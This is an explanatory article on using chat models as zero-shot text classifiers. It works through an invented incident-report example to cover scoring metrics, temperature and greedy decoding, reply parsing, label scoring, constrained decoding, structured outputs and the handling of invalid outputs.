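# Zero-shot chat models as text classifiers: single-label prompts, temperature zero, response caching and the comparison with fine-tuned encoders

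## How does a chat model act as a classifier?

Text classification is the task of assigning a piece of text to one of several categories fixed in advance. Spam filters do it, and so do programs that route customer messages to the right department. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Naive Bayes, Text Classification, and Sentiment*, group it with everyday tasks such as sorting mail and grading homework. The usual way to build a text classifier is to train a program on examples that people have labelled, often thousands of them. The user can instead describe the categories in plain words to a chat model, a large language model of the kind behind ChatGPT, and ask it to name one. This is called zero-shot prompting if the request contains no labelled examples. It avoids the work of labelling training examples, but the reply may not be one of the categories, and the same request may produce a different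 reply at another time.

### The task and its scores

In an invented example, a company collects reports of workplace incidents and wants to file each one under "harm" (somebody got hurt), "no harm" (the report makes clear that nobody did) or "no evidence" (the report doesn't show whether anybody did). These categories are the label set, the fixed list a classifier must choose from. People who know the filing rules read a batch of reports and give each one its gold label, the label that counts as correct.

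A benchmark compares classifiers on the same texts, using gold labels and an agreed scoring rule. *BTZSC* (Aarab, 2026) is a benchmark built from 22 English datasets covering sentiment, topic, intent and emotion, with label sets of 2 to 77 categories.

Researchers have to keep some of the labelled texts, the test split, out of development, whether they are training a classifier on examples or writing a prompt. Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, point out that a researcher who tries several prompts on the same texts and reports the best score will tend to pick a prompt that scored well on those texts by chance. They suggest using 10–20% of the labelled data to draft prompts, 40–60% to choose among them and 20–30% for the final score.

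Suppose the test split has 100 incident reports and a classifier produces this confusion table:

| Gold label | Predicted "harm" | Predicted "no harm" | Predicted "no evidence" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| no harm | 2 | 66 | 2 | 70 |
| no evidence | 0 | 6 | 14 | 20 |

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, which here is (4 + 66 + 14) / 100 = 0.84. That is only 0.14 higher than the score of a program that always answers "no harm", which would get 0.70 because 70 of the 100 reports carry that label.

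F1 looks at one label at a time. Precision is the share of the classifier's uses of a label that were right, and recall is the share of the texts with that gold label that the classifier found. The course slides *Text Classification* (2026) give the standard way to combine them:

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

The classifier assigned the label "harm" to six reports, four of them correctly, so precision is 4/6 = 0.67. Ten reports had the gold label "harm", so recall is 4/10 = 0.40. F1 for "harm" is then 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.90 for "no harm" and 0.76 for "no evidence". Macro-F1 is the plain average over labels, (0.50 + 0.90 + 0.76) / 3 = 0.72. The program that always assigns "no harm" has a macro-F1 of only 0.27, because it scores zero on the two labels it never uses.

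Aarab made macro-F1 the main score because it gives a rare label as much weight as a common one. The gap between accuracy and macro-F1 is not always large. The best chat model in that benchmark, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral, averaged 0.71 on accuracy and 0.67 on macro-F1. For the company, the recall of 0.40 probably matters more than either average, because it means the classifier missed six out of ten injuries.

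### Encoders and chat models

An encoder model, such as BERT, RoBERTa or ModernBERT, turns a text into vectors (lists of numbers). The BERT family learns by predicting words from the words on both sides of them, according to the lecture slides *Introduction to Large Language Models*. To make a classifier, an engineer adds a classification layer and fine-tunes the model, which means training it further on labelled examples of the task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) puts the usual number of examples at thousands to hundreds of thousands.

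The classification layer computes one raw score, or logit, for each label, and the classifier returns the label with the highest score. A classifier with the labels "harm", "no harm" and "no evidence" will return one of them even for a soup recipe, because it has no other output. Yin, Hay and Roth (2019) observe in *Benchmarking Zero-shot Text Classification* that a conventional classifier treats its labels as index numbers. Renaming "harm" to "category 0" would change nothing, and adding a fourth label means collecting new examples and training again.

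A chat model works on tokens, the units of text (a word or part of one) that a language model reads and produces. It computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary based on the text so far, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process until it produces an end marker. Fang and colleagues describe the prediction of each token as a very large logistic regression, in which the model condenses the input into a vector of features and each possible next token has its own set of weights on those features. This last step resembles the encoder's classification layer, except that it chooses among tens of thousands of tokens or more instead of three labels.

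A chat model's reply isn't confined to the label set. The model may return "harm", "Harm." or a whole paragraph. A response that yields no permitted label, such as a refusal, is an invalid output. But because the label set is part of the prompt, adding a label takes only one more line of text.

### Logits, temperature and greedy decoding

The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. With a temperature T, it reads:

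```
p_i = exp(z_i / T) / sum_j exp(z_j / T)
```

Here z_i is the logit of token i, and the sum runs over all candidate tokens. Suppose only three tokens have a real chance of starting the reply to an incident report, and each word is one token. "No" has logit 2, "harm" has logit 1, and "The", which would begin a sentence of commentary, has logit 0.

| First token | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 0.2 |
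|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | 2 | 0.665 | 0.9933 |
| "harm" | 1 | 0.245 | 0.0067 |
| "The" | 0 | 0.090 | 0.00005 |

At T = 1 the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11. At T = 0.2, dividing the logits by T gives 10, 5 and 0, and the exponentials become about 22,026, 148 and 1. When the software samples, it draws a token at random, with probabilities in proportion to these exponentials. The same report would get a reply beginning with "harm" about one time in four at T = 1, and about one time in 150 at T = 0.2.

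To see what happens as T shrinks further, compare any token with the top one. Their ratio is

```
p_i / p_max = exp(-(z_max - z_i) / T)
```

If z_i is below z_max, the exponent goes to minus infinity as T goes to 0, so the ratio goes to zero and the top token's probability goes to one. (Tokens that tie exactly for the top share the probability equally.) At T = 0 the formula would divide by zero, so software usually skips the random draw and takes the highest-scoring token, which is called greedy decoding. In theory this makes the reply a fixed function of the prompt, but hosted models do not always return the same reply to the same prompt at temperature zero.

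Greedy decoding does not always find the most probable reply. The lecture notes for Columbia University's *COMS 4705* present it as an approximation, since the number of possible replies grows exponentially with their length, making a full search impractical. This can affect the incident labels because two of them begin with "no". Suppose "no" has probability 0.5 as the first token and "harm" has 0.4, and that after "no" the model splits evenly between "harm" and "evidence". "No harm" and "no evidence" then each have probability 0.25, below the 0.4 for "harm". Greedy decoding still picks "no" first, so it cannot return "harm" as the label. Labels that start with different tokens avoid the problem.

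### One report from prompt to score

One example report reads, "Forklift clipped a storage rack at 14:10. Driver complained of a sore wrist, finished the shift." Its gold label is "harm" because any injury, however slight, counts as harm under the company's rules.

Fang and colleagues recommend putting the task and the expected output in the system prompt, which sets the model's general behaviour, and the text to classify in the user prompt. A script following this advice puts the three labels and an instruction to choose exactly one in the system prompt, and the forklift report in the user prompt. It sends both prompts to the model with the temperature set to zero. The raw response is "No harm." with a capital letter and a full stop.

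The script saves that string unchanged. To extract a label, it converts the string to lower case, strips the punctuation and looks for an exact match in the label set, which gives "no harm". The gold label is "harm", so the answer is wrong, and the script counts the report as one of the five under "no harm" in the top row of the confusion table. After the hundredth report, the script computes accuracy and macro-F1.

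Extraction is easy to get wrong. A script that only checked whether the response contained the word "harm" would have found it in "No harm." and counted the answer as correct. Longer replies are harder to parse. Fang and colleagues asked a model to rate how specific a student's study goal was from 0 to 2, without prescribing a format, and the reply listed five numbered observations before giving a score of 1. They also warn of replies such as "two", which a script looking for a digit would miss. Aarab avoided parsing by taking the option with the highest next-token probability, one of several ways to guarantee a permitted label.

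A model's answer can differ from the gold label because the model made an error, the prompt was unclear or the label itself is wrong. When Fang and colleagues compared a model's ratings with those of experts on ten conversations, three agreed and the other seven were each one point too high. In explaining one of the high ratings, the model praised the goal as measurable and actionable, which is not the same as specific, so the prompt had probably defined specificity too loosely. The sore wrist could be a similar case. If the prompt doesn't say that slight injuries count, the model has to choose a threshold itself, and a person new to the task would have the same trouble. Brown and colleagues concede that zero-shot tasks are sometimes "unfairly hard" because even a person may need an example to understand the task.

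### Where zero-shot classification came from

Sorting texts by the meaning of the label names is older than chat models. Yin and colleagues credit "dataless classification", a method from 2008 that mapped texts and label names into a common space built from Wikipedia and picked the best match. Much of the later work used "zero-shot" loosely, for systems trained on some of the labels and tested on the rest. Yin and colleagues proposed a stricter definition, in which the classifier sees no labelled data for any of the labels. To meet it, they turned each label into a sentence such as "this text is about sports" and used a BERT model, trained on general datasets of textual entailment, to predict whether the text implied that sentence. On ten Yahoo topics, their combined models reached 45.7% accuracy, against 10% for always giving the same answer. A BERT classifier trained on Wikipedia's categories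 did better on topics, at 52.1%. Accuracy also depended heavily on how the labels were phrased, with 48.4% for the bare label name and 26.0% for a dictionary definition in its place.

A year later, Brown and colleagues dropped the entailment step. They described each task in a prompt to GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, without changing its weights. When a task offered fixed options, they compared the probabilities the model gave each one. For two-way classification, they gave the options meaningful names such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0. On StoryCloze, a test of choosing the right ending for a short story, GPT-3 scored 83.2% with no examples and 87.7% with 70 examples in the prompt, while the best fine-tuned model scored 91.8%.

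### Three things "reproducible" can mean

Suppose the company publishes its macro-F1 of 0.72 and an outsider wants to check it. The outsider could do a replay, which repeats the extraction and scoring on the 100 saved responses without calling a model. A replay should return exactly 0.72, and any other result means there is an error in the code or the files. The outsider could also do a re-run, which sends the same 100 prompts to the same model again and tests whether its answers are stable. Only a new study, which uses another model or another prompt, can show whether the finding holds beyond one model and one wording.

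Calling a model again can give quite different results from replaying its saved responses. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) describes a system in which language models read a few hundred data analyses and list the decisions on which the analyses diverge. The model interface offered no control over temperature, so the developers kept a response cache, which returns the saved response when a request is repeated. Repeating an unchanged step from the cache gave byte-identical output, but when the developers called the models again on identical input, the number of decision points ranged from about 281 to 317.

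A replay also needs the original scoring choices. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audited a ranking of eight model variants and found that the full ranking did not hold up. Four other results depended on undocumented choices, including how long to wait before declaring a slow model unavailable. Such choices can change a headline result even when every saved model output stays the same.

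Outsiders often cannot re-run studies that used commercial models. In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) examined 18 software-engineering studies that used OpenAI models and had published their materials. Only five were complete enough to run, and none of the five reproduced fully. Missing files and broken code caused many of the failures, but in at least four of the 18 studies OpenAI had retired a model. One study had reported that 79.9% of its program translations from Python succeeded, while fifteen repetitions gave a 95% interval of 45.6% to 55.3%. That study had named its model only as GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to pick a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. It is hard to say whether they re-ran the original experiment or carried out a new one on a different model. In *Making every stage of medical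 device document assessment with large language models* (2026), a hosted Gemini model gave some prompts a different label on the second day, even though its identifier had not changed.

The official terms for repeating a study are of little help here. *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), from ACM, the main professional society for computing, uses "reproduced" for a different team with the same experimental setup and "replicated" for a different team with a different setup. Until that year, ACM had used the two words the other way round. Angermeir and colleagues found that repeating a study on a commercial model fits neither definition, partly because the model may have changed, and they use the words interchangeably. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026), a test on questions about H5N1 bird flu, uses "repeatability" for asking the identical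 question several times and "reproducibility" for asking it in five different wordings, which is a new study in the terms above.

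## How can the model be made to return exactly one label?

A chat model can reply with any string, so a script that needs one of three labels must either search a free-form reply for a label or restrict what the model can write. Restricting the output gives a stronger guarantee, but it requires more control over the model than many hosted services offer.

### Asking for one label and parsing the reply

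The weakest method is to ask for one label in the prompt. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) had models rate the sentiment of reviews and told them that "the answer must be a single label and one word". A model may not follow this instruction, so the script still needs a parser, the code that turns a reply into a label or marks it invalid.

Chen and Li (2026), in *What Changes When Fact-Verification Scores Improve?*, asked two small open models, Qwen and Llama, whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. Their strict parser accepted a reply only if it matched a label exactly, apart from spaces at either end. On one dataset, FEVER, all 48,000 of Qwen's full-label replies passed, while 2,515 of Llama's 48,000 failed. A more lenient parser, which ignored case and punctuation and accepted a label followed by an explanation if only one reading was possible,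 recovered 1,695 of the 2,515. In nearly all of those 1,695, Llama had given a label and then started to explain it.

A lenient parser has to guess, and there are several ways to guess wrong. These invented replies to incident reports would all cause trouble for a script that searches for label names:

| Reply | Labels a simple search finds | Probable meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "I wouldn't call this harm." | harm | no harm |
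| "No evidence of harm." | no evidence, harm | no evidence |
| "Minor injury." | none | harm |
| "The driver reported a sore wrist, which" | none | unknown, because the reply hit the output limit |
| "I can't judge whether this was harm or no harm." | harm, no harm | no answer |

One partial fix is to search for the longest label first and remove each match before looking for shorter ones. "No harm" then counts only as "no harm", not also as "harm". Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, did this so that "very positive" would not also match "positive". The fix doesn't help with "No evidence of harm", because the script removes "no evidence" and then still finds "harm". *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* rejects every reply that names two labels. A script could take the first label named instead, but it would then return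 the wrong label for "Harm is possible, but there is no evidence".

Chen and Li's lenient parser treats a reply as invalid if it contains a negation or an expression of doubt. The company would need an exception to that rule, since two of its labels begin with "no". To handle synonyms, the script's author can add a line that maps "injury" to "harm", but with every such line the author takes over a little of the classification from the model. Single-letter codes can be confused with ordinary words. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of how well models judge the reach of cultural norms, takes the first standalone letter from A to F as the answer on one task. That rule would return A for a reply that begins "A driver complained".

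The parser should not have access to the gold label. Someone who can see the right answer while interpreting unclear replies will probably decide too many of them in the model's favour. *TIPS* (2026), a study of ambiguous questions, fixes its parser in advance and calls it "label-blind".

Refusals are hard to parse because they often repeat the options. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet replied to one request that it "cannot provide a judgment of 'good' or 'bad'", which contains both labels without choosing either. This is a practical concern with sensitive text. Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Anxiety Detection on Social Media*, gave two hosted models the same prompt and Reddit posts from forums on anxiety, depression, bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 returned a valid label every time, but GPT-5.6 Luna returned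 no readable label for 15.1% of the posts. Huynh and Pham attributed this to poor instruction-following, because the rate hardly changed (14.9%) when they deleted the names of the conditions. That is weak evidence, since a post about wanting to die is just as distressing without the word "suicidal" and could still prompt a refusal. They had planned to count refusals separately, but their results give only the combined rate, so it is unclear why the labels were missing.

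### Output limits, prefilling and logit bias

A short output limit saves money and prevents long replies, but it doesn't ensure that they contain a label. Chen and Li allowed 16 tokens, and between 93% and 99% of Llama's invalid replies, depending on the dataset, reached that limit. Some of those replies began with a label, and others had not reached one yet. The saved text doesn't show whether a higher limit would have helped. The limit matters more with a reasoning model, which writes intermediate text, often hidden, and can use up all its tokens before the answer begins.

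Prefilling means the script writes the first words of the reply and the model continues from there. If the reply already begins "Label:", the model has less room for an opening sentence of commentary. Cook and Song prefilled the opening of a JSON object (a common format for structured data), up to the quotation mark just before the label. They copied the exact tokens from three sample outputs of each model. Copying the tokens is sensible because fixed text can force an unnatural boundary between tokens, as Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues explain in *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024). Many vocabularies store a word together with the space before it, so a prefill that ends in a space leaves the model to continue with an unusual token. Token healing removes the last token of the fixed text and lets the model choose a new one that begins with the removed characters. Prefilling controls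 only the start of the reply, and some hosted models reject it.

Logit bias adds a fixed number to the logits of chosen tokens before the softmax:

```
z'_i = z_i + b_i
```

A large negative b bans a token, and a positive b makes it more likely. In the earlier example, the logits for the first token were 2 for "no", 1 for "harm" and 0 for "The". Banning "The" gives "no" a probability of 0.73 and "harm" 0.27. Adding 5 to the logits of both "no" and "harm" has almost the same effect, because the probability of "The" drops to 0.0007 and the ratio between the other two stays the same.

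Logit bias is usually the same at every position, so it can favour the tokens "no", "harm" and "evidence", but it can't enforce the rule that "evidence" may only follow "no", or that the reply must stop after "harm". Welleck and colleagues note that discouraging words is easier than forcing them. Logit bias works well if each label is a single token and the output is limited to one token, because there is then only one position to control.

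### Scoring every label

Label scoring does without free generation. The script attaches each label in turn to the prompt and reads off the probability that the model gives to each of its tokens. The score of a label y with tokens t_1 to t_n, given the prompt x, is the sum of their log-probabilities:

```
s(y) = sum over i = 1..n of log p(t_i | x, t_1, ..., t_(i-1))
```

The classifier returns the label with the highest score. Since s(y) is a sum of log-probabilities, exp(s(y)) is the probability that the model would write the label when sampling at temperature 1. Dividing each exp(s(y)) by their total over the label set gives probabilities that sum to one, which a script can use as confidence values. Cook and Song also include the probability that the reply ends after the label. Without it, the probability for "harm" would include every reply that starts with that word, such as "harm was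 avoided".

A log-probability is never above zero, so each extra token can only lower the sum, and long labels tend to lose to short ones. A common correction divides by the number of tokens:

```
s_LN(y) = s(y) / n
```

The choice between these formulas can change which label is chosen. Suppose that for one incident report the model gives the complete reply "harm" a probability of 0.35, "no harm" 0.22 and "no evidence" 0.18, with the remaining 0.25 going to other text, and that "harm" is one token and the other labels are two each, not counting the end marker.

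| Label | Probability | Sum of logs | Sum per token | Sum per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| harm | 0.35 | **−1.05** | −1.05 | −0.26 |
| no harm | 0.22 | −1.51 | **−0.76** | −0.22 |
| no evidence | 0.18 | −1.71 | −0.86 | **−0.16** |

Each rule picks a different label. The last column divides the sum by the length in bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. EleutherAI's note *Multiple Choice Normalization* favors bytes over tokens because two models may split the same word into different tokens. EleutherAI's widely used evaluation program reports accuracy under both the plain sum and the per-byte score.

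Only the plain sum ranks the labels by how likely the model is to write them. The per-token score is 0.35 for "harm" and 0.47 for "no harm", the geometric mean of 0.40 (for "no") and 0.55 (for "harm" after "no"). Nothing about the report justifies the higher score for "no harm". Oostermeijer (2026), in *Accuracy and Normalized Accuracy under Length Bias*, also found that dividing by length often over-corrected on multiple-choice benchmarks and favoured long answers. His alternative computes each answer's probability under an explicit assumption about how long answers tend to be.

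SGLang, a tool for running language models, by default picks the option with the highest average log-probability per token. In an extreme example, its documentation warns that even strong models will get the capital of France wrong with this method if the options are "Paris" and "Antidisestablishmentarianism". Once the long word has started, its remaining tokens are nearly certain, which raises the word's average.

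Cook and Song tried a milder correction from machine translation, which divides the sum by ((5 + n)/6) to the power 0.6, where n is the number of tokens. The divisor is 1 for one token and about 1.10 for two, so "no harm" would score −1.38 and "harm" would still score higher, at −1.05. Another method measures how much the prompt raised the label's log-probability by subtracting its log-probability without the prompt. According to EleutherAI, Brown and colleagues used this method on three of their GPT-3 tasks and gave no reason beyond better results.

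Scoring 77 or 151 labels token by token takes many steps. Cook and Song reduce the number by arranging the labels in a prefix tree, where labels with the same beginning share a path, and scoring only the tokens where the tree branches. This removed 96% of the steps on a set of 77 banking requests. It would remove none for the incident labels, because their tree branches in two at every token. All of these formulas need token probabilities, which some hosted models don't return.

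### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model generate its reply but blocks, at each step, every token that would lead outside the permitted outputs. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write it as a mask followed by renormalisation:

```
p_c(t | prefix) = p(t | prefix) × allowed(t) / Z
Z = sum of p(t | prefix) over all allowed tokens
```

Here allowed(t) is 1 if some permitted output continues the prefix with token t, and 0 otherwise. In the incident example, assume that "no" as a first token always leads to one of the two labels that start with it, so its probability is 0.22 + 0.18 = 0.40. The mask allows "harm" (0.35) and "no" (0.40), so Z is 0.75 and their probabilities become 0.47 and 0.53. After "no" it allows only "harm" and "evidence", and after a complete label it allows only the end marker. The reply is therefore always a valid label,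 unless it is cut off before it finishes.

At each step, the software has to know which tokens can continue a valid label, and a label can span several tokens. For example, "medical_bill" might be split into "medical" and "_bill". *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets* (Xu and Bouyarmane, 2026) builds a prefix tree of characters and computes in advance which tokens are allowed at each node. It also handles labels that are prefixes of other labels, such as "get" and "get_user". After "get", the software must allow both the end marker and a continuation, or the model can't return one of the two labels.

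### Labels that share a first token

Greedy decoding with this mask picks "no" first, because 0.40 is more than 0.35, and then "harm", because 0.22 is more than 0.18. It therefore returns "no harm", although "harm" is the most probable label by a wide margin. This is the same weakness of greedy decoding seen earlier with labels that share a first token.

The mask didn't cause this error, because greedy decoding without it would also have chosen "no" and ended at "no harm". With the same prompt and greedy decoding, a mask can only change replies that would otherwise have been invalid, since every token in a valid greedy reply is already both allowed and top-ranked.

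Masking introduces an error of its own if much of the probability after a token belongs to outputs outside the permitted set. *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (Ye, Jain and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a shop whose catalogue contains "soccer gloves", "used shirts" and "used soccer shoes". A customer wants something related to soccer shoes. The model gives "soccer" a probability of 0.6 as the first word, mainly because it could lead to "soccer shoes", which the shop doesn't sell. After "soccer", the mask allows only "gloves", so the shop recommends soccer gloves 60% of the time, although the unrestricted model gives that phrase a probability of only 0.06. The shop recommends "used soccer shoes" 36% of the time, although it is the better match and the unrestricted model gives it a probability of 0.324.

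Ye and colleagues compare this with an ideal in which each permitted output keeps its relative probability:

```
P_S(y) = P(y) / P(S)
```

P(S) is the total probability of all permitted outputs. They prove that, for every value of p_b, the probability the model gives to outputs outside the set, there are cases where the gap between this ideal and masked sampling is at least on the order of ln(1/(1 − p_b)). The gap is measured as KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. A particular label set may have a smaller gap. Listing the labels in the prompt is still worthwhile when a mask enforces them, because the mask has little to remove if the model already puts almost no probability outside the set.

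Their remedy repeats masked sampling and accepts each result with a probability equal to the product of the Z values from its sampling steps. This cancels the division by those values during masking. It would accept "soccer gloves" about one time in ten. They designed the method for catalogues with millions of entries, which are too many to score individually, but with three labels it is simpler to score them all.

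This seems to contradict a proof by Nguyen and colleagues that, with the same prompt and output format, masked sampling returns the correct answer at least as often as unmasked sampling, provided that the mask permits that answer. Masking divides the correct answer's probability by the product of the Z values, none of which is above 1. Both results hold because Nguyen and colleagues compare masked sampling with unmasked sampling, while Ye and colleagues compare it with their ideal. Suppose the 0.40 behind "no" were split into 0.30 for "no injury", 0.06 for "no harm" and 0.04 for "no evidence". Masked sampling would still raise "harm" from 0.35 to 0.47, as Nguyen and colleagues predict, but under the ideal of Ye and colleagues it would rise to 0.35/0.45 = 0.78.

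The ideal may not be the better classifier here. "No injury" means nearly the same as "no harm", and together the two have a probability of 0.36, slightly more than "harm". Scoring whole labels discards the synonym's probability, while the mask adds it to labels that begin with the same word. The mask gives the more sensible answer here, but only because the synonym happens to start with "no".

To deal with the shared first token, the company can score whole labels with the plain sum, which returns "harm" in the original example. It can also replace the labels with codes that are one token each, such as A for "harm", B for "no harm" and C for "no evidence". The first token is then the whole answer, and greedy decoding returns the most probable code. But the codes have no meaning, and a model may favour certain letters whatever they stand for, so the probabilities of A, B and C may not match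 those of the words. Cook and Song found that codes reduced accuracy somewhat. A third option is to rename the labels "injury", "safe" and "unclear", which keep the meaning and probably start with different tokens.

### Structured outputs

Most users of hosted models can't apply a mask themselves. They can send a schema, a formal description of the reply they want, and the host enforces it. For the incident reports it could look like this:

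```
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {
   "label": {"type": "string",
             "enum": ["harm", "no harm", "no evidence"]}},
 "required": ["label"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
```

The "enum" line lists the permitted values of the label field. OpenAI promises in its guide to this feature, *Structured Outputs*, that replies will follow the schema. An older feature, JSON mode, only ensures that the reply is valid JSON, so the label field could still contain any value.

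The promise has two exceptions. The reply may hit the output limit before the JSON is complete, or the model may refuse for safety reasons. A refusal arrives in a separate field, so the script can count refusals without having to guess at them from free text. If the user instead directly applies a mask that permits only the three labels, a model that would have refused has to return a label, and the saved reply doesn't show that this happened.

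A schema can hold only a limited number of labels. OpenAI accepts up to 1,000 enum values per schema. Xu and Bouyarmane put the practical limit for Google's Gemini at about 120, and infer a few hundred for Anthropic from its 180-second limit on preparing a schema. All three limits are far below the 74,719 entries in the American system of medical diagnosis codes. Xu and Bouyarmane's own prefix tree took 67 milliseconds to prepare 100,000 values, so the limits come from general-purpose software, not from the task.

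A valid label can still be wrong. OpenAI warns that the model will try to fit the schema even when the input is unrelated to it. The incident classifier would give a soup recipe one of its three labels, just as an encoder would. The condition set by Nguyen and colleagues fails here because the mask excludes the correct answer. Adding a fourth value, such as "not an incident report", would meet the condition. If the host enforces the schema one token at a time, the shared-first-token problem also remains.

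### Counting invalid outputs

Every method except a strict mask leaves some invalid outputs, and the researcher has to decide how to score them. Suppose a chat model classifies 1,000 reports and returns 870 correct labels, 90 wrong labels and 40 invalid outputs. A fine-tuned encoder, which can't produce an invalid output, gets 890 of the same reports right, or 89.0%.

| Rule for the 40 invalid outputs | Calculation | Accuracy of the chat model |
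|---|---|---|
| Count as wrong | 870 / 1,000 | 87.0% |
| Drop | 870 / 960 | 90.6% |
| Assign "no harm" by default | (870 + 28) / 1,000 | 89.8% |
| Retry | between 870 and 910 / 1,000 | 87.0% to 91.0% |

The chat model loses to the encoder by two points under the first rule and beats it by 1.6 under the second, although its replies are the same. The third row assumes that 70% of the 40 reports have the gold label "no harm", as in the earlier test split. The default label is then correct for 28 of them, regardless of what the reports say, and the chat model again beats the encoder.

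Benchmarks usually count invalid outputs as wrong. *JMed48k* (2026), a test built from Japanese medical licensing exams, justifies this on the grounds that every model is then scored on the same number of questions and none can improve its accuracy by declining the hard ones. The drawback is that the score then mixes the ability to choose the right category with the ability to follow the format. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), which tested models on sorting documents into sixteen categories, one model failed to give a readable category for 9 of 38,377 documents, and another, Mistral 7B, failed for 2,771. Excluding the unreadable replies raised Mistral's accuracy by about three points on every prompt but did not change the ranking of the prompts.

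Dropping invalid outputs is harder to defend when comparing classifiers, because it tests them on different reports. The encoder's 89.0% includes the 40 reports on which the chat model failed. If those were difficult and the encoder got only 20 of them right, it got 870 of the other 960 right, which is 90.6%, the same as the chat model. Researchers who drop invalid outputs should drop the same reports for every classifier. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (2026), which sorts security threats into types, excludes invalid outputs from its standard scores but also reports an F1 score lowered according to how many there were.

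Retrying after an unreadable reply may achieve nothing. *ScopeBench* resent its unreadable cases to the models with the same prompt and recovered none of them. Changing the prompt for the second attempt might work better, but then the hardest reports go through a different classifier from the rest. Giving unreadable replies a default label makes more sense in daily use than in a benchmark. The company might file them all under "harm" so that a person looks at them, and accept the lower accuracy.

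Computing F1 requires a further decision, because an invalid output has no predicted label. The simplest approach counts it only against the recall of the gold label. Cook and Song instead spread invalid outputs as evenly as possible over the wrong labels, which also lowers precision. For some metrics, the formula already determines how invalid outputs count. For one dataset of scientific claims, Chen and Li used a score of the form 2C/(P + R), where C is the number of correct answers, P the number submitted and R the number the benchmark expects. An invalid output reduces P, so it lowers the score less than a wrong answer would.

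Huynh and Pham recommend publishing the share of readable replies next to the accuracy. Readers can then convert between the first two rules themselves. Dividing the accuracy with invalid outputs counted as wrong by the share of valid outputs gives the accuracy after dropping the invalid ones: 0.870 / 0.960 = 0.906.

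## Do output constraints and prompt wording change the labels?

A mask guarantees a valid label, but researchers have disagreed since 2024 about whether it also makes the answers worse. Most of the reported decline comes from other changes that accompany the mask, either because the prompt asks for a different format or because the model has to answer before it has reasoned. Prompt wording can also change labels, although part of the published effect comes from how researchers scored the replies.

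### How the dispute began

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested five models on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. They compared replies in plain text, in a format the prompt asked for, and in JSON mode. On the reasoning tasks, stricter formats generally lowered accuracy. When asked to join the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo got 56.7% right in plain text, 25.2% when the prompt asked for JSON and 1.8% in JSON mode.

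The 1.8% arose because every JSON-mode reply from GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model answered before reasoning. The experiment had mixed two comparisons, one between constrained and unconstrained output and one between answering directly and reasoning first.

On the classification tasks, JSON mode often matched or beat plain text. Gemini 1.5 Flash, choosing among 49 diseases, scored 41.6% in plain text, 60.3% when prompted to answer in JSON and 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped by limiting the possible answers, but this is doubtful because JSON mode would accept any disease name.

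Kurt disputed the results in *Say What You Mean*, a post on the blog of .txt, which sells software for structured output. Later experiments have mostly supported the view that the original comparison was unequal.

### The same prompt with and without a mask

A fair test of the mask keeps the prompt and requested format the same and only switches the mask on or off. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did this in *The Format Tax* with six open models, three reasoning benchmarks and four formats. They found a significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations. In 36 of those, the effect was already present when the prompt requested the format without the mask. The mask alone caused a loss in only three. On average, the format request lowered scores by 3.9 points and the mask lowered them by 1.6.

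Masking raised the share of replies in the requested format from 55.7% to 92.2%, but accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Lee and colleagues also searched malformed replies for an answer, so the unmasked models lost little accuracy by getting the format wrong. Masking would have looked much better if the script had rejected malformed replies.

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open models from four families on maths problems and letter puzzles. To hold the reasoning fixed in one experiment, they had one model solve the last-letter task in free text and a second model turn that text into a final answer, with or without a mask. The mask raised accuracy by 2.8 to 5.8 points for all six Qwen models in this comparison. The largest gains, up to 17.4%, came from masks that also restricted the content of the answer, for example to exactly four letters. A mask that permits only three labels also restricts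 content, but a model that nearly always returns a valid label has little to gain from it.

Very small models seem to do worse when a schema is enforced. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) tested three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters on 1,000 short problems each. Enforcing a schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and replies that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The 19.7% includes correct answers in malformed replies, and counting those as wrong lowers it to 12.0%, one point above the score with the schema. By that count, enforcing the schema raises the score on true-or-false questions, the closest of the five problem types to classification, from 27.2% to 33.3%. Both scores are below the 50% expected from random guessing, so these models were probably too weak for the task with or without the schema.

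A second experiment by Ray is harder to explain. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model turned 200 requests into calendar entries. Every reply was valid with and without enforcement, but enforcement lowered the share of correct entries from 91.5% to 48.0%. Nearly all the errors were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The proof by Nguyen and colleagues rules out masking alone as the cause. Either the prompts differed, or the software blocked some correct replies, perhaps by fixing the order of the fields or the spacing. The software is a plausible cause because Ray also found that the accuracy of one model, SmolLM2, depended on which program ran it.

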